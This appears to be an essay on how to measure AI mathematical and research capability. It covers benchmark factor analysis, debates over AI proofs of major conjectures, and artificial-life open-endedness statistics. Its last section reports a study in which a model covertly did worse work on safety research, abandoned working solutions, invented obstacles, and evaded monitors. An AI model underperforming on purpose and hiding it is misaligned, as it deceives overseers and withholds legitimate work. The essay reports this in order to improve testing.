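The table can't show which ability is strongest, since each row uses a different scale. Solving 3% of a set of open math problems may be more impressive than playing a game 62.7% as efficiently as a beginner. The essay *General capability* makes the related objection that benchmarks may rank models correctly without measuring how much better one is than another. A model that solves 4% of open problems instead of 2% isn't necessarily twice as capable.

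### One general ability or many separate ones

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI has studied whether a single factor explains this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41 benchmarks to place models on one scale of general capability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines an earlier version of the data with principal component analysis. If $x_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, this method looks for weights $w_b$ that make the combined score

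$$
c_m=\sum_b w_b\,x_{mb},\qquad \sum_b w_b^2=1
$$

vary as much as possible between models. The best set of weights captured about half of all the variation in the data. Every weight was positive, and the twelve largest were all between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single benchmark dominated.

The second-best combination was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software over many steps but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

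Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics. That weakness has not lasted, since Claude played a large part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but both worlds can explain the change.

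Rank correlations have the same ambiguity. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank in one field is a fairly good guide to its rank in another.

But Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these figures, because newer models are better at almost everything. An invented example with six models shows how large the effect can be:

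| Year of release | Model | Mathematics score | Games score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 2024 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2025 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2025 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 2026 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 2026 | F | 90 | 80 |

In every year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at games. Yet the rank correlation between the two abilities across all six models is 0.83, higher than Epoch's median. To learn whether improving one ability also improves another, researchers should compare models from about the same date, or train a model in one field and test it in another.

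A test that developers could not have prepared for would also help. In August 2026, Epoch AI reported that models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers had probably not trained them on. On MirrorCode, which tests rebuilding large software packages, models did nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that models can transfer skills to unfamiliar tasks, though rare programming languages share most of their logic with common ones.

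Epoch had a less encouraging result on another of its tests, EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a long, strategic board game. It found little or no sign that they improved with practice. Transferring skills from training may therefore be a different ability from learning from experience during use.

None of this establishes that the novel-solution rate reflects a general factor. The benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch's analysis are mostly exam questions and programming tasks with known answers. Testing this would require novel-solution rates for many models on the same problems, and such data are scarce. On the 68 Erdős problems, for example, four of the five models scored zero, so the scores vary too little to compare with other benchmark results.

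### Solving problems and finding them

A researcher's work includes deciding which questions are worth asking, defining the right concepts and building a theory that connects separate results. In their report on the June batch of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues write that discovering interesting conjectures and the right framework for them is at least as important as proving them. They say they have no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can do this. First Proof therefore measures only proofs, and a perfect score would not show whether an AI has the other abilities.

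Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

In *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, Cornelißen (2026) reports the declaration's argument that famous problems served as milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method. If an AI system can solve such a problem through a very long search among old methods, its solution is weaker evidence of a new method than a person's would be, even though the problem is just as hard.

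In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the declaration but rejects its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while for others solving problems is the goal and understanding is a means to it. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds. On this view, a count of solved problems measures something that many mathematicians value for its own sake.

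Gowers also gives an example of progress that a solution rate would miss. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which for cubes means that two positive cubes never add up to a third. He started by looking at the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He went on to find that repeatedly taking differences of $n$th powers eventually gives a constant sequence in which every term is $n!$. The attempt failed, so it would count as zero in any solution rate, but it led him to a pattern he could use later.

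Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, offers a different reply in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It may likewise take many people to interpret an AI proof. This is a good defence of the value of such proofs, but it doesn't show that the AI did the interpreting, so the gap in the measurements remains.

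### Whether the autumn 2026 proofs needed new concepts

In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. It said that developing new theory from scratch to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Several much larger results have appeared since then, and mathematicians have begun to examine where the ideas behind them came from.

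The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the zeta function result in OpenAI's October release, is the best understood. The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all its zeros, except some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that their real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1.

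Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to require them. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof fits Epoch's description from July and, like the unit distance proof, shows that recombining known ideas can produce a major result. Maksym Radziwiłł, another number theorist whose techniques the proof uses, said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

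The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is much harder to classify. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge found it while working with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody has read in full. The Lean community certified it within a day. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said soon afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Lean can check that each step follows without identifying which step, if any, contains a new idea. Until mathematicians understand why the theorem is true, the proof can't count as evidence that AI invents concepts or that it merely combines old ones.

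Mathematicians have started to study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December. Experts took about two weeks to begin to understand the quasi-Riemann proof, which was much shorter.

The Lean check shows whether AI can establish a theorem, which is a separate capability from explaining one. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an unread proof should not count as a proof, because people must be able to share it, understand it and gain insight from it. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians want, but what people call the result doesn't change what the Lean check shows.

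The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which OpenAI published on 4 December, is easier to trace to earlier work. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous deformation also matches it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six papers present infinitely many.

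Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that one of the two proofs follows a research programme that Morrison helped develop. It uses "lasagna modules", algebraic objects that Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich defined to tell four-dimensional spaces apart. The proof's central concept therefore came from people, and the AI used it to get a result that they had not reached. The other proof, which Lean has checked, uses monopoles, solutions to equations that mathematicians have applied to four-dimensional spaces since the 1990s. It may still contain a new technique, but a day after publication it was too early to tell.

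Epoch's description from July still fits the autumn results that experts have traced, but it is too early to extend it to the Riemann hypothesis, where the tracing has barely begun. Concept-building is also not the only important ability left to test. In remarks that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues for giving more credit to exposition and to finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Solution rates don't measure whether a system can find a better proof of a known theorem.

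### Why a finite test cannot show that novelty continues

The formal definition of open-endedness requires that surprising artifacts keep appearing no matter how long the system has been running. A finite record can't establish this or rule it out, because the system might stop or start producing such artifacts after the record ends.

Even a long run of successes may be a poor guide to general capability. Suppose system A finds 100 new solutions a month indefinitely. System B combines known techniques, which can yield only 10,000 solutions in total, and each month it finds 1% of those that remain. After six months A has found 600 and B about 585, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so a six-month test would not distinguish them. After ten years A is still finding 100 a month, while B is finding about 30.

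Researchers in artificial life, who build computer simulations of evolving organisms, also faced this problem. In 1992 the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed evolutionary activity statistics in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*. To compute these statistics, researchers divide an evolving system into components, such as genes or species, and record how long each one lasts. A useful component should survive longer than a useless one, so persistence is a sign of usefulness.

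Let $\Delta_i(\tau)$ be 1 if component $i$ is present at time $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The activity of a component that is still present at time $t$, and the average activity of all such components, are

$$
a_i(t)=\sum_{\tau\le t}\Delta_i(\tau),\qquad
\bar A(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t)
$$

where $D(t)$ is the number of components present. Components that have recently proved their worth form a separate measure, new activity:

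$$
A_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i:\,a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1} a_i(t)
$$

The sum includes only components whose activity lies in a narrow band just above a threshold $a_0$. To set the threshold, researchers run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the simulation in which births and deaths continue at the same rate but selection is random, so components survive only by luck. A component in the real system that lasts longer than luck can explain has probably survived because it is useful.

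Bedau, Emile Snyder and Packard applied these statistics in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998). They called evolution unbounded if new activity stays above zero while diversity or average activity keeps growing. The fossil record met this standard, but Echo, an ecosystem simulation, did not.

An equivalent for AI research would follow ideas after a system has produced them:

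| Artificial life | Equivalent for AI research |
|---|---|
| Component | A lemma, definition, algorithm or technique that the system introduced |
| Presence at a given time | Use of the component in new work during that month |
| Neutral shadow | A simulated literature in which each new paper picks its tools at random from those available |
| New activity | Components whose use has recently passed the level that chance would explain |

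For each component, the record would need a date, the result of a search for earlier versions, and every later work that depended on it. Part of this would be easy in Lean, because a program can list the earlier theorems that a proof uses. Researchers should count a system's use of its own results separately. When one result in OpenAI's October release builds on others in the release, for example, that is weaker evidence of their wider value than use by an independent group would be.

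Such a record could also give AI some credit for concepts and conjectures, which solution rates don't measure. If other researchers kept using a definition that an AI system introduced, the system would gain activity even if it had solved no problem on a list. However, popularity is an imperfect measure of value, and important ideas can go unused for years.

The statistics help distinguish a growing stock of useful ideas from a growing list of solutions that nobody uses again, but the basic limit remains. A verdict of "unbounded" still describes a trend in a finite record, and a simulation can receive it without producing anything people would find interesting. In *Passing the ALife Test* (2001), Alastair Channon showed that Geb, a simulated world of evolving creatures, met the criteria for this verdict.

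### Why a low rate is weak evidence of inability

A correct solution to an open problem proves that a system could solve it under the test conditions. A failure can have many causes other than a lack of ability. For example, the model may have run out of money or tokens, the software may have deleted the model's notes, or the verifier may have rejected a correct answer.

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot do some kind of research. A capable model has a 20% chance of scoring zero because of a fault in the set-up, while an incapable one always scores zero. After a zero, the probability that the model is capable is

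$$
\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 1}\approx 17\%
$$

That is a real drop from 50%, but it is far from showing inability. Repeating the test with the same faulty set-up would hardly lower the figure further, because the fault would spoil every run.

A model may also hold back. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt described the work as safety research and about 16% when it described the work as capabilities research. Testing only the safety version would have understated what the model could do on these tasks by more than a third. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to notice the underperformance.

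The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, so it is not evidence that models hold back on the Erdős problems or on ARC-AGI-3. It is more relevant to tests of machine-learning research, where a model might object to the purpose of a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a newer model could score lower than an older one on such a test while being more capable.

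Testers can reduce the uncertainty by varying the task description, budget and software while keeping the problems fixed. If the score rises under any of these changes, the original result was too low. If it stays low under all of them, inability becomes a more likely explanation, but only for the model as it was during the test. Epoch AI points out that testing a model before release can't establish the limit of its abilities if it can learn while people use it.
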